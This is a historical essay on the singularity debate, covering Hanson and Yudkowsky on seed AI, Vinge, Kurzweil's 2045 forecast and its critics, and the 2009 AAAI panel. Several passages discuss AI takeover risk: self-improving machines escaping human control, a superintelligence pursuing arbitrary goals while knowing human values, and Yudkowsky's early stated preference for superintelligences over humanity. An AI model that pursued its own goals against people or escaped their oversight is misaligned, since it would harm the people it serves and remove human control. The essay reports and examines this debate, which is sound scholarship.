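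Finney suggested that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to have a noticeable effect. Once they did nearly all of it, he suggested, problem-solving might improve as fast as the computers themselves. Hanson replied that the economy would then double about every two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

Yudkowsky defended a much faster change. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, offered to supply the analysis that Hanson wanted from Vinge, because Vinge was busy. His case rested on a "seed AI", a program that might start out less capable than a person but could improve its own design. Beyond what he called the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence would let the program make itself more efficient, and so bring another gain at least as large. The idea is easy to express as a sum. Suppose the first gain is 1 and each gain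 leads to another one r times as large. The total gain is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is less than 1

With r = 0.5, the program's total gain is twice the first gain, and with r = 0.9 it is ten times the first gain. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if r stays at 1 or above while the program uses up its easiest improvements.

Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, saw no reason to expect an isolated program to find a very long run of big, easy improvements. He argued that people try the easiest big improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder even as people get better at finding them. Growth comes mainly from many small improvements made across the whole world economy.

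The two men also read the history of AI differently. Yudkowsky saw mostly failures and a few big successes, including EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb. Hanson replied that Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big successes. Lenat had moved on to CYC, a project to give a computer an enormous number of small pieces of everyday knowledge. Hanson added that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

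Yudkowsky thought such comparisons irrelevant, because evolution had shaped people from outside whereas a seed AI would redesign itself. Hanson answered that cultures also change themselves, by choosing what to teach their children. By 17 September Hanson thought Yudkowsky was the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. He asked which earlier kinds of growth Yudkowsky would accept as a guide, and suggested economic growth, animal learning and scientific progress, among others. Yudkowsky accepted none of them. He wrote that the outcome would depend on the facts of cognitive science and engineering, and that only people with technical knowledge could follow the reasons for his view.

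He also denied that he was alone, claiming Moravec and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler as allies. He was at least partly wrong about Moravec. Vinge had just described Moravec's scenario as a "soft takeoff", meaning a slow transition, in which ordinary humans keep the Earth and ruthless competition prevails elsewhere.

Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent published analysis in favour of explosive growth. Solomonoff's 1985 paper was a candidate, but it assumed that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Hanson rejected a similar assumption in Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity*. He wrote that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown for half a century without a matching fall in the doubling time. He asked the list for figures but gave none himself. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage only to illustrate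 feedback and did not consider the scenario plausible.

Other commentators thought the rest of the world would slow a superintelligence down. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower organisations. Sandberg argued that a small group was unlikely to get far ahead in every field because it would lack the necessary specialists. Chislenko doubted that better hardware would be enough. If programmers could model an insect in 1998, he wrote, a millionfold increase in computing power would give them "a lot of very fast insects".

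Benford put the point about friction mathematically, writing that a simple "resistive term", standing for breakdowns and failures of every kind, can always remove a singularity. Whether it does depends on how fast the resistance grows. If growth follows dx/dt = kx² − rx, x still becomes infinite at a finite date whenever it starts above r/k. If growth follows dx/dt = kx² − bx³, x levels off at k/b. To prevent a singularity, friction from laboratories, factories and governments would therefore have to increase faster than the feedback, and none of the commentators tried to measure either.

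Hanson himself expected the economy to speed up enormously one day. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists a June 1998 paper in which he suggested that this might happen in about 150 years. By September, in a paper whose abstract appears on the page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he thought it could happen within about 50 years, and that the economy might then double in as little as a month instead of every 15 years. He drew both estimates from historical trends, but they differ by a century, so the kind of evidence he preferred did not settle the timing either. He rejected the idea that one machine might achieve such growth on its own within weeks.

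### Vinge's doubts

Vinge still believed that the transition would be very fast, but he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He thought the worst case was an arms race in which two countries both believed that the first to build a superintelligence would win forever. Each would spy on the other and take greater risks as the end approached, which he thought might lead to extinction.

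He also imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never come. The likeliest reason, he thought, was a rule that he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It says that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

E = a·log H

Under the rule, whenever the hardware's power H doubles, the software's effectiveness E rises by a fixed amount, a·log 2. If H doubles every two years, hardware power grows exponentially but software effectiveness grows only linearly. Vinge did not claim the rule was true, and admitted he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

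Even so, the rule suggested what to watch for. Vinge would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers went on specifying exactly what large systems should do. He would expect the singularity if they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology and if, in ten or fifteen years, people described the most powerful systems the way they describe animals.

In mid-September Vinge ranked the possibilities, without giving probabilities. His first was a very fast takeoff through large networks of small computers. His second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up the same day, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman intelligence would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. This was a little unfair, because Vinge had given an argument from evolution for the speed,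 although he never gave the numbers Hanson had wanted.

### From hastening the singularity to fearing it

In his commentary for the symposium, Yudkowsky wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. He did not know whether it would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, but if he had to choose between people and superintelligences, he would choose the superintelligences. He reasoned that they would be better than people at working out what is truly good, and more likely to act on it. He believed that if they exterminated humanity, they would do so for reasons that any person who became as intelligent would accept.

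Yudkowsky noticed that this assumed moral questions have true answers. If morality is arbitrary, he wrote, he could be "suicidally wrong". He had also seen that instructions can go wrong, since a machine told to serve humans might change its definition of "serve" or "humans". He proposed imposing no goals and letting the machine reason its way to the right ones. Yudkowsky's commentary appealed strongly to Vinge's emotions, which made Vinge cautious about its conclusions. He noted that many successful ideologies had included the claim that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true.

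On 5 April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for "Singularitarians". Mark Plus, another Extropian, had coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity, but Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, used it for people who wanted to bring the event about "as fast as possible". Members of the Extropians list had complained of too little practical discussion, too few people with the resources to do anything, and too many poor messages. He would therefore approve each new member himself, and he hoped to attract AI researchers, novelists and Internet tycoons. He considered money scarcer than brains, so he was prepared to admit any millionaire who might be interested. His rules barred discussion of ethics, except in brief remarks, and of whether a future was desirable in principle.

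The next year he started the SL4 list, named after "shock level four", the top of his scale of how much strange future technology a person can contemplate calmly. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out a programme for building a seed AI that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. Also in 2000, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with backing from Brian Atkins, an Internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The institute's original purpose was to hasten the singularity. It later ran conferences on the subject and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

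Within eight months Yudkowsky had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. His earlier argument held only if a superintelligence would work out what is good and that knowledge would make it want to do good. The second condition does not follow from the first, because a machine could know exactly what people value and use that knowledge to pursue something else.

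Bostrom had said much the same in his commentary of 1998. He found it plausible that a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that he could hardly imagine why anyone would build it. Yudkowsky came to fear that somebody would build such a machine by accident. He turned to what he called "Friendly AI", the problem of giving a self-improving machine good goals that it would keep as it changed. In 1999 he had worried that the singularity might come too slowly. He now thought that an AI project could destroy humanity if it succeeded before anyone had solved that problem.

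## How did Ray Kurzweil put a date on the singularity, and how did computer scientists answer him?

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the singularity to a much larger public than the Extropians had, and he dated it to 2045. The biographical note in Kurzweil's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* credits him with leading the teams that built an early machine that read print aloud, the first software to recognise print in any typeface, and the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition system. He had therefore built AI systems for a living, but he published his forecasts in books for general readers rather than in research journals.

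Kurzweil came to forecasting through business. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalled realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, not because engineers can't get them to work. He began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products around the parts that would be on sale when he finished. This is sensible when an engineer knows what the product has to do and is only waiting for cheaper parts, but nobody had a design for human-level machine intelligence that needed only cheaper parts.

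### Four books

Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended by predicting machines whose intelligence people could not distinguish from their own. He later wrote that he had placed this in the first half of the twenty-first century, but the book's chronology had a computer passing the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

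In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil replaced the fifty-year window with a date. He expected a $1,000 computer to match one human brain by about 2020 and a thousand in 2029, when machines would routinely pass the Turing test. He also predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 years by 2019 and reach about 120 by 2029, and that people and machines would have merged by 2099.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI and added 2045 for the singularity. Before that book came out, Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. Kurzweil also expected people to connect their brains to networked computers during the 2030s, which would give them millions of times the computing power they were born with.

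Kurzweil's dates have changed less than what he predicts will happen by then. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That requires much more than passing the Turing test, since a machine could converse like a person without being able to run a laboratory or repair a roof.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts with a feedback loop in which people use the technology they have to make the next technology. In a second loop, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and then improves faster still. Kurzweil regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution and saw the same acceleration in both. The first cells took billions of years to evolve,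 whereas the World Wide Web had not existed a decade before he wrote.

The performance of a single technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near some limit. Kurzweil's law allows for this because it claims that new technologies take over as old ones level off. Suppose a new technology takes over every ten years and levels off at a hundred times the performance of the one before. Overall performance then grows a hundredfold each decade, equivalent to doubling every 18 months, even though each separate curve flattens. Growth is faster than exponential if the replacements arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, but if one is late, growth stalls until it arrives.

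Kurzweil's best evidence was a graph of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth because the rate of growth was also growing. He expected Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to replace it, probably three-dimensional circuits built from molecules.

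The graph is good evidence that growth in computing began before the chip and could continue after it. It is weaker evidence for a law, because it covers only five technologies, and so only four transitions from one to the next. Those four transitions don't guarantee that a sixth technology will be ready when chips stop improving. Solomonoff had also assumed, in 1985, that a new technology would be ready in time, and he called this assumption faith.

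Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have calculated this total by applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years.

A year of progress is hard to define. One way Kurzweil measured progress was by how long a new communications technology took to reach a quarter of the American population: 35 years for the telephone, 31 for radio and 7 for the Web. Those figures measure how fast people adopt inventions, not how fast they make them, and the Web spread quickly partly because many households already had telephone lines and computers.

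Kurzweil often told readers that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth turns explosive. But where an exponential curve seems to bend depends only on the scale of the graph. If the vertical axis covers ten times the range, a quantity that doubles every year appears to bend about three years later. Kurzweil acknowledged that growth would stay finite, and wrote that it would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

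### How he arrived at 2045

The calculation behind the date takes up about a page of the 2005 book. Kurzweil first estimated how much computing would reproduce what a human brain does. Three methods gave about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and he used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. Rounding the world's population up to ten billion gives a figure for everybody together:

10¹⁰ people × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

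He then assumed that the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing by 2030, up from $10¹¹ when he wrote. In the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. One year's spending would then buy 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, the same as all human brains. He did not count this as the singularity, because it was not yet a profound expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶:

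($10¹² ÷ $10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

10³⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 10⁹

Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045 because he expected the computers made that year to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The date depends heavily on how fast computing gets cheaper after 2030. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil said that the power of information technology doubled about every year, or grew a billionfold in thirty years. But his calculation requires the same improvement in about fourteen years. He also gave other starting figures. By 2030, he wrote, $1,000 would buy a thousand brains' worth of computing, or 10¹⁹, and with specialised chips and idle computers on the Internet it might buy 10²⁰ in the early 2030s. The table takes the early 2030s as 2031 and shows when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ at different steady rates of improvement.

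| What $1,000 buys, in calculations per second | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ in 2031 | 2061 | 2076 | 2091 |
| 10¹⁹ in 2030 | 2053 | 2065 | 2077 |
| 10²⁰ in 2031 | 2051 | 2061 | 2071 |

None of these dates is as early as 2045. To reach 10²⁶ by then, computing power per dollar would have to double every six to eight months. Kurzweil's own trend roughly implies this. If the doubling time fell from three years around 1930 to one year in 2001, and kept falling at the same rate, it would be about seven months by 2038. So his date is consistent with his graph, but only if growth keeps accelerating for four more decades, because steady exponential growth is too slow even at the rate he claimed for 2005.

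Most of Kurzweil's other numbers affect the date less. With a doubling time of seven months, the date would move back about six years if matching the brain took a thousand times as much computing as he assumed, and about two years if the world spent a tenth as much on computing.

The billionfold threshold matters more, because a thousandfold threshold would bring the date forward by almost twelve years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed Kurzweil's forecast in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It found no clear reason why the singularity should come at that threshold, or why events in the early 2030s would not already be profound and disruptive. The group also noted that Kurzweil compared all human brains with the computers made in one year, not with all the computers in use. The difference is small if computers last only a few years.

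Kurzweil's calculation does not include software, without which 10³⁵ calculations per second would not produce intelligence. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not sufficient. He expected researchers to work out the brain's methods by scanning it, because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. He predicted effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s and software with human abilities by the end of that decade. AI Impacts pointed out that this argument shows only that software will improve quickly in some sense. Kurzweil never compared software's progress with that of hardware or measured it in years.

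### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil adopted Vinge's word "singularity" but used it to describe a different future. Vinge expected minds so far beyond people that nobody could foresee what they would do. Kurzweil admitted that he too had found it hard to look beyond human-level machines when he wrote his first book, but by 2001 he believed people could reason abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. He argued that physicists similarly draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole without having been there.

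He was also confident because he expected people to become part of the new intelligence. He predicted that robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers, letting people add to their thinking. The machine part would double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so by the 2030s most of a person's thinking would happen outside the original brain. After the singularity there would be no distinction between human and machine, and civilisation would still be human. This resembles Vinge's intelligence amplification, but Vinge had worried that amplified people might be no safer than machines.

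Kurzweil's optimism depends on people merging with machines early enough, but he expected human-level AI in 2029, before most people would have enhanced their brains. In his own questions and answers, machines with access to their own designs then improve themselves in faster and faster cycles, until unenhanced people can no longer follow. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which Kurzweil said would mark the singularity. If machines could redesign themselves in 2029, and a thousand dollars bought a thousand of them soon afterwards, the explosion might come within a few years, well before 2045. If it came much later, something other than computing power must have held it back. Kurzweil chose 2045 because of the amount of computing hardware he expected by then, and he gave no argument that self-improvement would become too fast for people to follow in the same year.

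### Three answers in 2000

Computer scientists began to answer Kurzweil before he had chosen 2045. The first widely read reply, Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), accepted his forecast. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of Kurzweil's 1999 book before publication. He wrote that he had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until someone he respected argued that they were close. He had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010, but progress in molecular electronics had persuaded him that they could improve until 2030. Computers would then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he considered enough to achieve what Kurzweil and Moravec envisioned.

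Joy worried about what people might do with such power. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might need only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause enormous harm. Unlike bombs, the products could also copy themselves. He concluded that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work, and cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. The precedent is not close, because a country that gives up biological weapons loses little commercially, whereas Vinge had argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings an advantage.

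Kurzweil rejected most of Joy's remedy. He argued that a ban would deprive people of great benefits and drive the work underground, making it harder for responsible scientists to develop defences. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building devices that could reproduce in the natural environment. He and Joy often appeared together as optimist and pessimist, but Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy's view that the technology was feasible. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that accelerating progress would shorten it to 25 years.

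On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a public symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy spoke. So did Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the astronomer Frank Drake, and John Holland and John Koza, who had pioneered programs that evolve solutions to problems. Several established AI researchers debated the question at Stanford, though none had taken part in Hanson's online symposium two years earlier.

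The forecasts troubled Hofstadter, but he could not dismiss them. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he called the books of Kurzweil and Moravec an intimate mixture of good ideas and rubbish, and said the two were hard to separate because the writers were intelligent. Critics did face this difficulty. The hardware graph, for example, was careful work, but Kurzweil used it to support claims about immortality and the fate of the universe.

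Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, made the first sustained attack on the link between hardware and intelligence. In "One Half of a Manifesto", which the website Edge published later in 2000, he objected to a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that computers would soon overtake people because processors were improving exponentially. Lanier replied that software had not kept up. Large programs were brittle, programmers had to build on old code they could not replace, and new software tended to grow slower and more bloated until it used up the gains from faster hardware. Vinge had raised a similar possibility with his "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law".

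Kurzweil answered Lanier with the example of speech recognition, which he knew from his own business. By his figures, a program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, while one that recognised 100,000 words and continuous speech cost $50 in 2000. This disproves the claim that software never improves. However, the newer program also ran on much faster computers and sold in far larger numbers, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better software. Speech recognition also had a clear aim from the start. Lanier's objection is stronger for general intelligence, because nobody could specify what such a program had to do.

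### Why stop at computers?

By 2008 critics were also questioning whether one could infer much about the rest of technology from trends in computing. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading Kurzweil's 2005 book. He accepted that people might build superintelligent AIs, build molecular robots and upload their brains within a century, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He also denied that the prospect excused anyone from dealing with war, poverty, disease and climate change.

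Aaronson thought progress in fields such as transport and energy had slowed. That is a serious objection to a law that Kurzweil applied to technology in general. Kurzweil would reply that information technology will come to underlie everything of value, including energy and manufacturing. But he expected this to happen through nanotechnology in the 2020s, so the reply relies on another of his forecasts.

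### The complexity brake

The best-known technical criticism was "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published in *Technology Review* in October 2011. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and set up an institute for brain research, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for him. They argued that human-level AI was very unlikely by 2045, though they did not claim it was impossible.

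According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. To understand the brain by 2045, scientists would have to work vastly faster than they had so far. Allen and Greaves instead expected progress to slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". In the passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Each further step in understanding therefore takes more work than the last.

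The complexity brake can coexist with exponential growth in computing. If scientists collect twice as much data every year but each new insight needs twice as much data as the one before, they gain one insight a year. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that Kurzweil, in his book, confused the growth of biological data with the growth of insight. Neither Linden nor Allen and Greaves measured the brake, so they could not show that understanding was slowing as much as their argument needed.

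Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied the next day that scientists could scan and simulate a brain without understanding it. Allen and Greaves had already considered this route and compared it to simulating a bird in flight, where an engineer needs a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy and must also know how the parts work together. A brain scan might supply some of that knowledge, but a static map of connections would not record how strongly each cell responds or how the connections change as the brain learns.

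Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only the 2001 essay and ignored arguments in the book. The complaint was reasonable, because the book has a chapter of replies to critics that covers software and the complexity of the brain, but it did not show that those replies were good. Kurzweil then answered several of the criticisms one by one.

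Allen and Greaves wrote that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and that there was no guarantee it would keep working. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, in which physicists can predict the behaviour of a whole gas but not the path of one molecule. The comparison fails to answer them, because physicists can derive a gas's behaviour from the way its enormous number of similar molecules move. Computing had gone through only five main technologies, each with its own history, and Kurzweil had no theory from which to derive the rate at which new ones would arrive.

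Kurzweil had better evidence against the objection that software improves too slowly. He cited a report by President Obama's science advisers about a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also cited Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and drew much of its knowledge from ordinary documents rather than hand-written rules. These examples show that software does improve, but they don't answer the main objection, because solving a known problem faster is different from finding a way to do something that no program can yet do.

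**The brain is too complicated.** Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain precisely for its task. Kurzweil replied that the genome, once compressed, contains only about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain. That is too little to describe each of the brain's trillions of connections separately, so much of the wiring must repeat a few patterns or arise through growth and learning. This was his strongest reply, and it rules out a separate genetic design for every circuit. But a short description can still be very hard to discover and to understand, just as people have studied chess for centuries even though its rules fit on a few pages.

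**Understanding grows too slowly.** Kurzweil answered that scientists immersed in the details of a problem tend to underestimate how fast their field will move. His example was the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced only about 1% of the genome halfway through its fifteen-year schedule. Some critics expected it to take centuries, but it finished on time because its output kept doubling, and 1% is only seven doublings from 100%. But sequencing has a definite end, and the project's scientists could count how much of the genome was left. Nobody had a comparable measure of how much of the brain scientists understood, so the example does not show that neuroscience was 1% of the way to its goal, or that its progress was doubling.

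Kurzweil and his critics both focused mostly on the brain, but the language models of the 2020s came from the third route, building something from scratch. Allen and Greaves had thought this route unpromising because earlier AI programs were so brittle. Engineers trained the new models on huge amounts of text without first needing a detailed theory of the brain, which weakens the complexity brake as an argument against capable AI. It does not vindicate Kurzweil's account, because he had expected the crucial software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

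### What the books changed

Kurzweil's effect on public attention is easier to establish than his effect on researchers. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a press profile, called *The Age of Spiritual Machines* a best-seller and credited it with reviving a long-languishing debate about machine intelligence. When an early version of his essay on accelerating returns appeared in 2001, members of the Extropians list were soon discussing it, and one called it "a pretty good essay". *Nature*, *The Boston Globe* and *The New York Times* reviewed his 2005 book. Janet Maslin, the *Times* critic, found it startling in scope but thought much of Kurzweil's thinking was unrealistic.

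In February 2011 *Time* put the singularity on its cover with the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". By then Kurzweil was giving about 60 public lectures a year and was the subject of two documentaries. Bill Gates had called him the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. Google hired him in 2012.

The publicity tied the singularity to Kurzweil's version. *Time*'s cover line was about living for ever, which neither Good nor Vinge had made part of the definition, and some critics treated the whole idea as a religion. Aaronson and Allen both chose titles that played on that of Kurzweil's book. A computer scientist who found immortality by 2045 absurd could easily dismiss the intelligence explosion along with it, although Good's argument doesn't depend on humans merging with machines or on the date.

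## Why did most AI researchers reject the singularity in the 2000s and 2010s?

Many AI researchers of the 2000s expected machines to match people eventually. Carnegie Mellon University held a one-day conference about life in 2050 when it opened a computer centre named after the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, most of the experts there thought computers would reach or surpass human reasoning within fifty years. Researchers were much more doubtful about what Good and Vinge said would follow. The evidence for this doubt comes mostly from public statements by prominent people, because polls mainly asked researchers when machines would reach human level.

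### A special issue in 2008

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), devoted an issue to the singularity that was hostile from the first page. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette compared the singularity to the Rapture, in which some Christians expect believers to rise to heaven. He noticed that believers in the singularity tended to predict great advances just soon enough to save themselves from dying. He mainly criticized Kurzweil's promise of endless life, not the idea of self-improving machines. He accepted that engineers would one day build a conscious machine, though perhaps not for centuries.

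Most of the invited writers were not AI researchers either. They included neuroscientists, an economist, a philosopher, a nanotechnologist and a science journalist, and much of what they wrote concerned consciousness and uploading. The journalist John Horgan argued in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* that the brain was far too complex to replicate soon, since neuroscientists did not even know how it stores memories. That is a good reason to doubt that people will soon upload their minds, but it matters less to Good's argument, which doesn't depend on copying a brain or building a conscious machine.

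IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), an abridged edition of the issue, includes short answers from ten technologists and scientists. Five were clearly sceptical, three were broadly favourable, and two mostly discussed other things. Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil had built on, called himself a sceptic and said he did not know why. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and listed domed cities and jet packs among the predictions from his childhood that had not come true. His examples show that vivid forecasts often fail, but they are weak evidence against the singularity because he chose only failures.

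Only two of the ten were then working mainly on machine intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter thought a singularity might happen some day, but doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta was building software modelled on the human cortex, expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps quite soon, but said that runaway growth would never happen, because exponential growth uses up exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time. Growth must therefore stop at some point, but machines could be far ahead of people by then.

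In the issue's main article on AI, Rodney Brooks argued that people are machines, so engineers should in principle be able to build equally intelligent ones, though he strongly suspected that nobody would before 2030. A true AGI would need at least the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100. He expected the singularity to be "a period, not an event", during which machines improve generation by generation. He thought people would have nothing to fear, because they would put the same technology into their own heads and always stay a step ahead. Like Kurzweil's optimism, this argument assumes that brain implants improve at least as fast as computers.

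Vinge had the last word, and stood by his claim that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. He borrowed Robin Hanson's image of the tasks that only people can do as dry land in a rising sea. The land had once been a continent, but by the end of the 1900s it was an archipelago. The image fits Brooks's view at least as well as Vinge's, because the sea covers the islands gradually, one at a time.

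The issue also contained a two-page table, IEEE Spectrum's *Who's who in the singularity* (2008), in which the journalist Paul Wallich used colours to show who expected a singularity and when. Green meant a "true believer" who expected one by 2038. In an online comment, Bostrom objected that Wallich had coloured him green while correctly quoting him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. Someone who expected it around 2036 could fit both descriptions, but "true believer" is a misleading label for someone who thinks it probably won't happen in the next 25 years. Bostrom also disowned what the table called his central argument. The table is better evidence of how the magazine saw the debate than of what the participants believed.

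### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, came closest to giving an official verdict. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the chairs. Among them were Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a desert race in 2005, Tom Mitchell, a pioneer of machine learning, and Andrew Ng, who later helped found Google's deep learning group. Under its terms of reference, which mentioned Good and Vinge by name, the panel was to consider the timing of possible successes, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence.

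The members worked in three subgroups. David McAllester, who worked on machine learning and automated reasoning, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe's subgroup was to study the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz's covered ethical and legal questions. After several months of emails and telephone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for altering genes, and the chairs liked the comparison with scientists who took responsibility for their work. But they thought the circumstances were quite different, because the biologists had faced sudden advances and had put some experiments on hold, whereas AI researchers openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing.

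*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the panel's results in August 2009. The panel had reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion and expressed "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public that these radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. The other subgroups gave examples of these problems, such as malicious software that studies its victims, privacy, legal liability for a machine's mistakes, and machines that appear to have feelings.

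The panel still considered the question open. Members broadly agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a clearer account of the forms it might take, which the chairs wrote would help people judge how likely one was. This fits awkwardly with the advice on what to tell the public, because if researchers still had to define an explosion before they could judge its likelihood, they had little basis for assuring anyone that it was unlikely.

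Horvitz and Selman gave conclusions but hardly any argument. They did not identify a mistake in Good's or Vinge's reasoning, and they offered no dates, although the panel had been asked about timing. They called their report interim, and AAAI's page on the study lists no final report. The panel is therefore fairly good evidence of what senior researchers believed in 2009, but not of whether they had good reasons.

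A front-page article in The New York Times, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), reported that the group generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the Internet, which was one of Vinge's four routes. Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were replacing religion, and that their ideas echoed the Rapture. That perception may explain why researchers kept their distance, but an argument about self-improving machines can be sound even if some of its proponents have religious motives.

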